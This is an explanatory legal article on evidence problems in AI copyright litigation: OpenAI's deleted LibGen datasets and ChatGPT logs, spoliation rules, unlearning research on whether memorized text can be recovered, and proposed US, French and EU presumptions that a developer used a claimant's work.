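The US government has backed OpenAI on fair use. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, it wants Judge Stein to assess training separately from outputs and to address any infringing output with a remedy aimed at outputs. If he agrees, evidence that ChatGPT reproduced an article might lead to an order about what ChatGPT may display, but would count for little in deciding whether the training was fair use.

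The government also rejects Chhabria's theory that AI-written works could harm authors by flooding the market. The law professor Matthew Sag agrees with the government and notes that the theory was not part of Chhabria's holding, since Meta won. If Stein accepted the theory, the authors could try to prove harm with sales data, without showing that ChatGPT had reproduced anyone's text.

The New York judge may also consider a recent ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court whose decisions don't bind him, against a defunct legal research startup that had used material from the legal database Westlaw. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in AI cases anyway, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

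Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers alone are suing over 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a decision on 2 November. On 6 November, Judge Stein allowed the 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. He does not appear to have ruled by early December. He could leave some questions for trial, such as whether ChatGPT's replies replace the original articles.

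## What happens when training data or logs have been deleted?

A US court can penalize a company for spoliation, which means losing or destroying evidence it had a duty to preserve. The heaviest penalties usually require proof that the company meant to keep the evidence out of a lawsuit. OpenAI faces accusations of spoliation over the loss of the pirated books it used to train early GPT models and the loss of billions of ChatGPT conversations. No court appears to have decided whether either loss was spoliation.

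### The rules on lost evidence

Suppose a developer trained a model on a folder of e-books that included *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented novel from earlier sections, and later deleted the folder. The author can seek sanctions under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers lost electronic data, but she has to show that the developer had a duty to keep the folder. This duty begins when a company knows, or should know, that data may be relevant to a pending or reasonably expected lawsuit. A letter threatening to sue would usually be enough. A general sense that AI training is legally risky usually wouldn't, because otherwise every developer would have to keep all its data indefinitely.

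Once the duty begins, the company must take reasonable steps to preserve the data, normally by imposing a litigation hold, which is an instruction to stop routine deletion. If it made sensible backups and a flood destroyed them all, it hasn't broken the rule. The rule also doesn't apply if the data can be replaced, for example with another copy from the firm that hosted the training run.

If she can't replace the folder and its loss harms her case, the judge may do what is needed to repair the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the deletion. The judge can go further and tell the jury to presume that the folder would have hurt the developer's case, but only after finding that the developer intended to deprive her of it; gross negligence isn't enough. The News Plaintiffs point out that under *Hoffer v. Tellone*, a 2025 decision of the federal appeals court for New York, a party need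 only show that this intent is more likely than not.

Rule 37(b) applies when a party disobeys a discovery order. It doesn't require intent to deprive the other side of evidence, which Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest sanctions. Judges still consider whether the disobedience was willful, how long it lasted, whether a milder sanction would work and whether anyone had warned the party. Plaintiffs therefore have a good reason to get a preservation order early. If the developer then deletes data carelessly, the court may bar it from making an argument at trial that it could have made under Rule 37(e).

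| Rule | What the judge must find | What the judge may do |
|---|---|---|
| 37(e)(1) | The party failed to take reasonable steps to keep data it should have kept, nothing can replace the data, and the loss harms the opponent | Order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" |
| 37(e)(2) | The same kind of loss, plus intent to deprive the opponent of the data | Presume the data was unfavorable, tell the jury to do so, or end the case |
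| 37(b) | The party disobeyed a discovery order | Treat facts as proved, exclude evidence or arguments, or end the case |

### Books1 and Books2

In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the shadow library LibGen. Stein (2026) recounts in *Opinion & Order* that OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), the authors suing OpenAI allege that two other employees later downloaded more books from the site. They also allege that OpenAI called the datasets "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally and chose blander names for its published GPT-3 paper to hide the piracy.

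OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022. The authors' brief *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation Entry 996* (2025) says that, after consulting business staff, its own lawyers and outside litigation counsel, OpenAI deleted everything it had taken from LibGen. The brief adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company has never deleted any other training dataset.

The authors learned of the deletion in March 2024, when OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them "due to their non-use". OpenAI repeated this explanation to the court in April. But in January 2025 Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer testifying for the company, said that the decision had involved legal counsel. OpenAI's outside lawyer then told him not to answer further questions about it, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications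 between lawyers and clients about legal advice.

In May 2025, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it wouldn't stop the authors from asking about non-use, so she ordered another deposition. In June, the company tried to replace its two 2024 statements with versions that didn't mention non-use. It also said that, in the lawsuit, it would not offer any non-privileged reason for the deletion. When Trinh testified again in July, he named people involved in the decision but, on instructions from OpenAI's lawyers, refused to discuss even non-privileged facts about the reasons.

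On 1 October 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce internal emails and Slack messages, including some about the deletion, because most of the disputed documents weren't legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). She postponed ruling on the authors' request for communications with lawyers.

### The fight over the lawyers' messages

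On 24 November 2025, Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about LibGen and the reasons for the deletion. She held that OpenAI had disclosed a privileged reason when it mentioned non-use, and had made its privilege claims a "moving target" by changing position. She also thought that by denying willful infringement, OpenAI was in effect claiming good faith, which would entitle the authors to see what its lawyers had told it.

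Judge Sidney Stein reversed this ruling on 6 February 2026. He reasoned that a company reveals no legal advice by saying it deleted data because it had stopped using it. He found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege only for communications with its lawyers. He considered its later claim that there were "no non-privileged reasons" poorly worded and its instruction to Trinh improper, but thought neither justified a waiver.

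Stein's answer on good faith depended on which side has the burden of proof. The authors must prove willfulness, which raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work. A court can reduce damages to as little as $200 if the defendant proves it acted innocently. OpenAI can deny willfulness without trying to prove innocence, and it told Stein that it would not present a good-faith defense. It therefore keeps its lawyers' messages private, but it can't have employees testify that they believed their conduct was lawful.

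The authors also sought the messages under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Wang privately reviewed a sample of the documents and refused to apply the exception, because any discussion of the deletion must have come after the downloads that the authors called criminal. She also rejected the idea that deleting data amid "substantial legal uncertainty" was enough to count as spoliation for this purpose. Stein agreed that the exception did not apply.

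### Was a lawsuit foreseeable in 2022?

OpenAI deleted the books in mid-2022, and the first author to sue over them filed in June 2023. The authors must therefore show that OpenAI should already have expected a lawsuit when it deleted the books.

The plaintiffs have some good circumstantial evidence that OpenAI anticipated a dispute when it deleted the files. Courts had already acted against LibGen, and the US Trade Representative had listed it as a notorious piracy market since 2017. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's employees knew they were using an illegal site. *Unsealed Briefs in Authors' Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (Authors Guild, 2026) goes further and claims that newly released documents show top executives knew the piracy was illegal. If OpenAI consulted outside litigation counsel before deleting the files, that also suggests someone had a dispute in mind.

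But a company can know it has done something people could sue over without expecting a lawsuit. OpenAI had not announced that Books1 and Books2 came from LibGen, ChatGPT had not yet launched, and companies also consult litigators about ordinary deletion policies. Attorney-client privilege covers legal advice on any subject, so claiming it doesn't imply that OpenAI expected a lawsuit. Work-product protection does depend on an actual or expected lawsuit, so if OpenAI claimed it for the same 2022 messages, the authors could argue that OpenAI expected to be sued.

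Based on the public evidence, the authors can plausibly, but not conclusively, argue that a suit was foreseeable. The messages that Stein protected might settle the question.

The authors may struggle to show much harm, even if they show that OpenAI had a duty to keep the datasets. OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say the versions are incomplete. The authors also say that OpenAI doesn't dispute copying their works. The missing files therefore probably matter less for the 194 works in the authors' summary judgment motion than for other writers who might join a class action and need to find their books in the data, as in *Bartz*.

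To get the harshest sanctions, the authors would have to prove intent. Their best evidence may be that OpenAI deleted only these datasets, since a company short of storage would have had little reason to single out its pirated books. OpenAI has also made its defense harder by refusing to give a non-privileged reason for the deletion, but the lack of an explanation doesn't prove the bad motive that the authors have to show.

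In July 2026, the news organizations told the court that the authors planned to file a separate spoliation motion before the summary judgment motions. The authors' September summary judgment brief describes the downloads and the renaming but has no section on spoliation. No separate motion appears to be public.

### The order to keep every chat

The dispute over ChatGPT's logs began after the Times had sued, so OpenAI can't say it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. In January 2024, four weeks after filing, the Times reminded OpenAI in writing to preserve its models' outputs. The duty to preserve them may have begun even earlier, because the News Plaintiffs say the Times had sent OpenAI a letter of concern by the spring of 2023. OpenAI describes that year's contacts as good-faith discussions and says the lawsuit came "without warning".

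It is harder to say how much OpenAI had to keep. ChatGPT users can delete their conversations, and OpenAI doesn't normally keep conversations held in Temporary Chat. In January 2025, the Times and the Daily News group asked Wang to make OpenAI preserve its logs. She refused to order "wholesale preservation" and told the parties to discuss the privacy and technical problems.

Four months later, on 13 May 2025, she changed her position and ordered the company to keep, and store separately, any output logs that it would normally erase, including chats that users had deleted. The order applied only to future deletions.

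In a brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) called the order unprecedented and compared it to stopping every Gmail user from deleting email because a few might have sent someone a copyrighted article. It argued that the law requires only reasonable and proportionate preservation, and that the news organizations still hadn't analyzed the many billions of conversations it had retained. It also said the organizations were only guessing that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats.

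OpenAI proposed to test that guess with two anonymized random samples, one of conversations it normally kept and one that also included conversations it would normally have deleted. It also offered to preserve the future chats of users whom the news organizations could show were generating relevant outputs. The news organizations rejected the proposal. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

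That inference is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how large the effect is, since people also delete chats about illnesses, salaries and homework. The order made it possible to measure the effect. If OpenAI complied, it kept conversations from the summer of 2025 that users had deleted, and an expert could compare them with conversations that users had kept. Suppose she searched 20 million of each and found 48 verbatim matches in the deleted chats and 24 in the others. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. She could then use the ratio to adjust for the deleted chats of earlier years, though OpenAI's regurgitation filter might have changed that ratio.

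In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty under the order to preserve newly deleted logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and to keep preserving chats from accounts that the news organizations flagged.

### Project Giraffe and the sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs moved for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had destroyed relevant logs and misled the court about its ability to search the rest. They had asked for sanctions before, as MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports, and in March Wang put off deciding.

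According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued. They say it also destroyed nearly all the logs from its programming interface, which businesses use to build their own products, and billions of chats that users had deleted or had told ChatGPT not to save.

The compressed chats differ from the destroyed ones because OpenAI can still read them. Its engineer John Vincent Monaco described decompressing stored chats to produce the sample of 20 million conversations. Compression can make a search slower and more expensive, but readable data isn't lost under Rule 37(e). The API logs may be a more serious loss, because the sample doesn't cover business customers.

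The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They describe each group as 5 percent of the sample, although 731,402 is under 4 percent. If the deletions happened while the order was in force, they are the stronger ground for sanctions under Rule 37(b). At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied, but she did not find a violation.

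The plaintiffs say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard and did nothing. The public version of the motion blacks out most of that testimony, so outsiders can't check their account.

The rest of the motion concerns Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. The plaintiffs say it began in May 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and produced tools for searching both the training data and large collections of chats. Yet in March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no "existing tool or mechanism" to search for the plaintiffs' intellectual property. In a sworn declaration two months later, Monaco said that searching a large collection of decompressed chats for particular content would require a custom system.

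Monaco was OpenAI's designated witness on this subject and was first deposed in January 2026. Magistrate Judge Wang found that he "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that the objections and his answers had obstructed the questioning, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). She ordered him to testify again. The plaintiffs say that in April he admitted OpenAI could search chat logs and had already assembled more than 80 million without identifying details.

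Whether this contradicts the earlier statements depends on what OpenAI could search. The prepared collection of 80 million chats is less than 1 percent of the tens of billions OpenAI holds, and a tool that can search the collection may not work on all of them. But the plaintiffs had also asked OpenAI to search each month's logs before deleting or compressing them. OpenAI keeps recent chats in searchable tables for about 30 days, and it searched some of these tables when Wang ordered a test for spoliation. The plaintiffs say OpenAI also searched logs from its programming interface, soon after they sued, for the examples in the Times's Exhibit J. This makes it harder to believe that a monthly search was impossible, though it may have been expensive.

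The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million logs, which would exclude its evidence that there were only 24 verbatim matches, but to let them keep using the sample to show how ChatGPT works. They also want a finding that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying from their articles, an order that stops OpenAI from arguing otherwise, a jury instruction, and their fees.

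### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in mid-August. MLex quotes it as saying that the plaintiffs want an "end run around proving their case", and that it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing an exceptionally large amount of evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the plaintiffs mischaracterized events and based their request for sanctions on discovery practices that are routine in heavily litigated cases.

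OpenAI gave more detailed answers in its earlier filings. It says that its users decided which chats to delete, under policies the plaintiffs had long known about. Wang's refusal to order wholesale preservation in January 2025 supports OpenAI's argument that it could reasonably continue those policies until May. OpenAI has also said that the Giraffe chats came from the same source as the 20 million sample, so the plaintiffs did not lose access to a separate body of evidence. It told the court that Giraffe's evaluations addressed a question closely related to, but different from, the one the plaintiffs wanted answered.

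OpenAI has also accused the Times of spoliation, and raised the matter in a letter to the court in July 2025. It says the Times secretly deleted evidence of Times employees' extensive use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court. Such records could be relevant to how useful the models are for purposes other than copying articles, but their loss wouldn't excuse OpenAI from its own duties.

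OpenAI's argument is strongest for the months before May 2025 and weakest for any chats it deleted while the order was in force. If the judge finds that OpenAI disobeyed the order, it can't defend itself by saying it thought the order was unreasonable, because it already made that argument and lost. The plaintiffs' request for a finding of "substantial and systematic" copying still seems excessive. Verbatim copying appears to be rare in the surviving logs, and nothing public shows that the deleted logs were very different. Telling the jury about the deletions and limiting what OpenAI can claim from the sample would be more proportionate to the loss.

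If OpenAI did mislead the court about its search tools, awarding fees would be a natural remedy, since the plaintiffs spent months on searches and motions that they say were unnecessary. The plaintiffs also ask the court to use its inherent power to punish misconduct. That power might cover false statements, but the drafters of the current Rule 37(e) wrote that courts should not use it to avoid the rule's limits on sanctions for lost data.

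In July, Wang told the parties to agree on a schedule for further briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to have become public by early December.

### Can a surviving model replace lost data?

Testing the model can replace deleted training data for only some questions, though a developer might argue that it replaces the data entirely. If an expert extracts a long passage of *The Lock-Keeper's Winter* from the weights, the author can show that the passage was in the training data without seeing the deleted folder. But researchers could extract almost none of *Sandman Slim* from models whose developers had certainly trained on it. If the folder held 100,000 novels, extraction might identify the most famous and leave the rest in doubt.

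Old checkpoints can help more when the question is whether the developer used a whole collection. If the developer saved the model's weights just before adding the collection to the training data, an expert could use that checkpoint as the reference model for membership inference. The expert might then show that the developer had used the collection, though usually not which titles it contained.

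A small record can be a better substitute for deleted training data than the model is. For example, people often download shadow libraries by torrent, a method in which each user's computer collects pieces of the files from other users. Each torrent has an identifying hash, so a record of that hash can help an expert work out which files someone tried to download after the files are gone.

This is one reason that the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* want its command history files, which record what someone typed on a computer. PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026) describes a joint report of 6 October in which the plaintiffs say the court has twice ordered Meta to produce these files, but they have received none from the servers used for torrenting. They want Meta to state whether it deleted any. Meta says it is still searching,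 and until it finishes, it will be unclear whether the files are lost or just haven't been found yet.

A model is a poor replacement for lost output logs because it can't show what users actually received. If only the prompts survive, an expert could run each one many times through the archived model and estimate how often it would have reproduced a given article. The expert would also need the system prompt, the filters and any retrieved pages from the time, because without them the test wouldn't match the product people used.

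### Filters, unlearning and retired models

Developers often change their products in ways that make later tests fail. A filter that blocks copied articles is the least troubling example. It does not change the weights, and although future logs will contain fewer copies, Rule 37(e) applies only to data that a company has lost, which excludes copies its product never made. The federal evidence rules encourage such repairs by generally barring plaintiffs from using them to prove that the earlier conduct was wrongful.

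Further training is riskier because it changes the weights. A developer that overwrites its only copy of the old model may destroy evidence of what that model had memorized. Keeping the old copy usually costs little. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, less than many laptops can hold. A developer that expects a lawsuit would struggle to argue that saving one such file was an unreasonable burden.

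Machine unlearning is further training, or a direct edit to the weights, meant to remove the influence of particular data. The only sure way to remove that influence is to train a new model from scratch without the data, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data, but they may leave much of the information in the weights.

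Two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich, trained a small Llama model to replace what it knew about the Harry Potter series with generic text in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), and it largely stopped behaving as if it knew the books. Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested the same model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) and found that it answered questions about Harry Potter roughly as well as the original model.

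Other researchers have recovered information by changing an unlearned model's weights. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their general abilities still retained, on average, 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to a coarser scale raised the figure to 83 percent, because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.

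Those studies mostly tested knowledge, but a copyright plaintiff usually needs the author's actual words. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an unlearned model a little extra training on general information about the Harry Potter books, and it then produced memorized passages word for word. The extra training material didn't contain the text of the novels, so the wording most plausibly came from the weights.

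An expert who retrains a model to recover removed text would need to show in court that the retraining didn't teach the model that text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a good control for this. They retrained models on some of the facts that had been removed, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy. For a novel, the expert could retrain the model on the odd-numbered chapters and test it on the even-numbered ones, then repeat the procedure with a novel published after the model was trained, as a comparison.

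If she recovers the passage, the developer can argue that the evidence was never lost. If she doesn't, her failure doesn't show that the original model lacked the passage, because the developer may have removed it successfully or she may have used the wrong method. Unlearning can therefore harm a plaintiff's case even when it is incomplete, unless the developer has kept the earlier weights.

Retiring a model doesn't destroy evidence if the company keeps the weights. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, for reasons unrelated to litigation.

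### When the law requires destruction

Some legal remedies require a company to destroy material that another plaintiff may need. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, along with copies made from them, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. That exception is important because a rightsholder outside the settlement might need the files to prove that Anthropic copied her work. The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy its models.

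The Times's original complaint asks the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its articles, a remedy the Copyright Act allows for infringing copies. The newspaper needs OpenAI to keep this material now but may later ask a judge to have it destroyed, when authors in the related cases could still be relying on it.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has made companies delete algorithms as well as data. In 2021, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. The order was meant to stop the company from profiting from data it had obtained deceptively, but a user who later sued over her own photo would have lost the chance to test the models. Such orders often exempt material that a law or court order requires the company to keep. A plaintiff who knows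 of an approaching deletion deadline should therefore ask for a preservation order before that date, since the company might doubt that an ordinary litigation hold qualifies for the exemption.

European privacy law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, except when the data is needed to bring or defend legal claims. A company may therefore be able to refuse a European chatbot user's request to delete a conversation that matters to a lawsuit, but it would have to justify keeping other users' conversations.

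Developers also face a conflict between copyright rulings. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library. Five months later, Wang treated OpenAI's deletion of its pirated books as possible evidence of willful infringement. Stein's reversal concerned privilege and didn't settle whether a jury may infer willful infringement from the deletion.

The conflict is less severe than it sounds, because Alsup objected to a library that Anthropic kept for general use, and a sealed copy that only lawyers and approved experts can open serves a different purpose. A developer could remove the books from its working systems and give a sealed copy to a neutral custodian until the related cases end. When the books are then destroyed, the developer could keep a list of their titles and file hashes so that a later claimant could check whether her novel was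 among them.

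## Who has to prove what was in the training data when records are missing?

The claimant normally has to prove what was in the training data, even if only the developer ever had the records. Courts can ease this burden when a developer hides evidence or, in Germany, when it answers too vaguely. Bills in the US Congress and the French parliament, and a resolution of the European Parliament, would have courts presume in some cases that the developer used the claimant's work. None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

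### Getting past the complaint

A French claimant must identify the work, establish her rights in it and show what the defendant did with it, according to *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), by the law firm Dreyfus. An American plaintiff has much the same burden. A novelist can prove the first two from her own files, but she usually needs the developer's records to prove the third.

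In the US, a plaintiff doesn't need the training records to start a case. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must state enough facts to make the claim plausible, which is a lower standard than probable. The federal appeals court for New York held in *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010) that a plaintiff may allege facts "upon information and belief" when the defendant controls the relevant evidence.

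The complaint in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* relied on ChatGPT's summaries of the plaintiffs' books and on an estimate of how many books were in the training data. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had given the sizes of two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, without naming their sources. The plaintiffs compared these sizes with an older collection of about 7,000 books and estimated that Books2 held around 294,000 titles. Few online collections were that large, so they alleged that Books2 came from a shadow library. They were right about this, but they wrongly linked the smaller Books1 to Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. OpenAI didn't ask the judge to dismiss the main copying claim, so she never ruled on whether this reasoning was enough.

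In October 2023, Judge William Orrick ruled on a similar argument in the artists' case against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. Sarah Andersen, one of the artists, had searched for her name on a website that indexes the LAION image datasets and found her work there. Orrick let her copying claim against Stability proceed and said the company could test her assertions in discovery. He dismissed the claims against the other two companies because the artists hadn't explained clearly enough what each had done, but he allowed them to try again.

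*Exploring an Agenda on Memorization-based Copyright Verification* says that getting from the complaint to discovery is a major hurdle for people who suspect that a developer used their data. This mainly affects people who have neither a model output that suggests their data was used nor a public description of the dataset. Developers now publish less about their datasets than OpenAI did in 2020, so newer plaintiffs may have to rely more on outputs.

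### Silence and vague answers

Reaching discovery doesn't help a plaintiff much if the records no longer exist. Besides the presumption against a developer that destroyed data to keep it from its opponent, American courts sometimes let a jury infer that evidence a party has but doesn't produce would have hurt that party. The plaintiff still has to persuade the jury overall. Neither rule helps her if the developer never made a list of its training data, or deleted the list before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

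German courts have no general discovery, but they can require the better-informed party to answer in detail, a duty called the secondary burden of presentation. It applies when the claimant has given concrete indications of what happened and can't find out more, while her opponent knows the details and can reasonably be expected to give them. If the opponent simply denies the allegation, the court treats it as admitted. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has applied this duty in file-sharing cases, where the owner of an internet connection has to say who else might have used it.

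A developer can meet the duty by explaining which sources it used and how it checked them for the disputed work. The claimant must then prove her allegation, so the duty does not truly reverse the burden of proof. A developer that says it doesn't know what it trained on is in a weaker position, because German procedure generally doesn't let a party plead ignorance of its own acts. In the GEMA case, the Munich court didn't need to rely on the duty because it took as given that the lyrics were used in training.

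### The TRAIN Act

The US Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners demand training records without first filing a lawsuit. An owner would swear to a good-faith belief that a developer trained a generative model on her work. If her paperwork was in order, a court clerk would have to issue a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies of her works from the training data, or records that identify them "with certainty".

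If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The bill doesn't say what would rebut this presumption. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the other side only to produce some contrary evidence, and the burden of persuading the jury stays with the party that had it originally. An engineer's sworn account of how the company excluded the work might therefore be enough to leave the question to the jury.

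The bill also has a gap where records are missing. It doesn't require developers to keep any, and it applies the ordinary rules for document subpoenas as far as practicable. Those rules require a company to produce only documents it already has. A developer that promptly and truthfully answered that it had no records would probably have complied and so avoided the presumption. Without a separate duty to keep records, the bill could even give developers a reason to keep fewer.

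Four senators from both parties introduced the bill in July 2025. It was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to *TRAIN Act* on the bill tracker PolicySoup. The House has its own version, which PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content* describes as the first to reach that chamber.

### The French bill

Under the French Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work as soon as any clue made that use plausible, even if no one had requested records. The clue could come from the system's development, its deployment or its output. The rule would cover only civil disputes, including those already in court when the law took effect.

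A provider could rebut the presumption by proving the contrary. French law allows any kind of evidence for this, but the provider would have to convince the judge, whereas in the US it would only have to produce some evidence. The best evidence would be a complete copy of the training data that an expert could search.

The presumption covers use, which is broader than training. If a chatbot fetched an article through retrieval, the provider might still have "used" it, so showing that the article was absent from the training data might not be enough to rebut the presumption. But use isn't the same as infringement, and a European developer can still invoke the exception for text and data mining. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026) records that a representative of the French developer Mistral told deputies that the company relies on this exception for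 training. The exception requires lawful access to the work, which the developer would normally have to prove too. Missing records could therefore make it harder for the developer both to rebut the presumption and to rely on the exception.

The bill has moved slowly since the Senate passed it unanimously in April 2026. In June, the performers' society Adami accused President Macron's party of obstruction for filing more than 100 amendments to the single-article bill (*IA : qui veut empêcher la protection des artistes ?*, 2026). A National Assembly committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026), so the final wording may differ from the Senate's. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

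### The European Parliament's resolution

In March 2026, the European Parliament passed the resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It asks the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a presumption for cases where the provider of a generative model on the EU market hasn't fully met certain transparency duties. Courts would then presume that the provider had used protected works for training, retrieval or generating replies, even if the claimant had no indication that her own work was used.

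The duties include an itemized list of every copyrighted item used in training. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, in documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, the list could have up to 15 billion entries, which at 100 bytes each would fit on a two-terabyte disk. Working out which entries are protected would be harder, since copyright arises without registration. A developer could list everything, but one accidental omission might still mean that it hadn't "fully complied". A preamble to the resolution says the presumption should apply "under certain conditions", so a later law could excuse small mistakes.

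The resolution doesn't specify what would rebut the presumption. A provider with an incomplete list should probably be able to rebut it by letting an expert search the training data.

The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) says that the Commission will investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement and explore whether they need further means of getting information, but it doesn't promise a presumption.

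### One paragraph and no records

Suppose the publisher of *The Lock-Keeper's Winter*, the invented novel from earlier sections, gets a model to produce one 90-word paragraph of the book. The prompt contains only the sentence that precedes the paragraph, and retrieval is off. The developer has no records of its training data and had no duty to keep any. A newspaper review that quotes the same paragraph is freely available online.

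| Rule | What the paragraph does for the publisher | What follows from the missing records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US rule | Probably gets the complaint past a motion to dismiss | The publisher probably can't prove use of the whole novel |
| German duty to answer | Obliges the developer to explain its sources | A bare "we don't know" probably counts as an admission |
| TRAIN Act | Supports the sworn belief | Probably nothing, if the developer answers the subpoena |
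| French Senate bill | Triggers the presumption | The developer probably can't rebut it |
| European Parliament's proposal | Nothing, because the publisher doesn't need it | They trigger the presumption and make it hard to rebut |

Under the ordinary rule, the publisher has trouble proving its case because the model could have learned the paragraph from the review. Suppose a jury initially thinks it 30 percent likely that the developer used the whole novel. If a model would memorize the paragraph 5 percent of the time from the review alone, and 6 percent of the time from the review and the novel together, the extraction should raise the jury's estimate only to about 34 percent.

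In France, the developer could point to the same review. The review would explain the output, but it wouldn't prove that the novel was absent from the training data. The paragraph it quotes is also part of the novel, and the Senate's text doesn't say whether using one paragraph counts as using the work, so a judge would have to decide.

### False claims

A presumption that the developer used the work makes false claims easier to win, as well as true ones. Suppose there are 100 disputes with no records, and in each the available clues make it 30 percent likely that the developer used the work. Under the ordinary rule, all 100 claimants lose, about 30 of them wrongly. If a judge considers 30 percent "plausible" enough to apply the presumption, all 100 win, about 70 of them wrongly. Because the presumption produces more mistakes in cases like these, supporters have a better argument in fairness: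 developers could have kept records and claimants couldn't, so developers should lose when the facts are unknown.

The opinion piece *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) argues that the French bill would lead to more lawsuits and require developers to prove a negative, which it calls impossible. "Impossible" is too strong for a developer that still has its training data, because an expert can search it. The objection is much stronger for older models whose data is gone, especially since the bill would apply to pending cases and developers can't now create records they didn't keep.

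The objection is also a good one for companies that build on someone else's model. The Senate's text covers providers of AI "systems" as well as models, so a start-up that built a chatbot on Meta's Llama might have to prove that a book wasn't in training data it has never seen. In *Amendement N° 27*, the deputy Midy (2026) raised the opposite problem, that a model's provider usually doesn't control how others deploy it. If a customer connected the model to a folder of pirated articles, for instance, the model's provider might have to explain why the chatbot quotes them. Midy proposed removing clues about deployment from the bill.

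*Amendement N° AC6*, by another deputy, Bothorel (2026), proposed much stricter conditions for the presumption. It would have applied only if the claimant showed that her work resembled known training data and that the system could reproduce characteristic parts of her work, and if the provider had no documents showing that it had excluded the work. The committee rejected the amendment. These conditions would have protected developers from weak claims, but a claimant who could compare her work with the training data would seldom need a presumption.

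In *Amendement N° AC9* (2026), Bothorel also proposed exempting providers that meet the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. The committee rejected that too. The public summary the act requires doesn't list individual works, so a provider could comply fully without a novelist being able to tell whether it had used her book.

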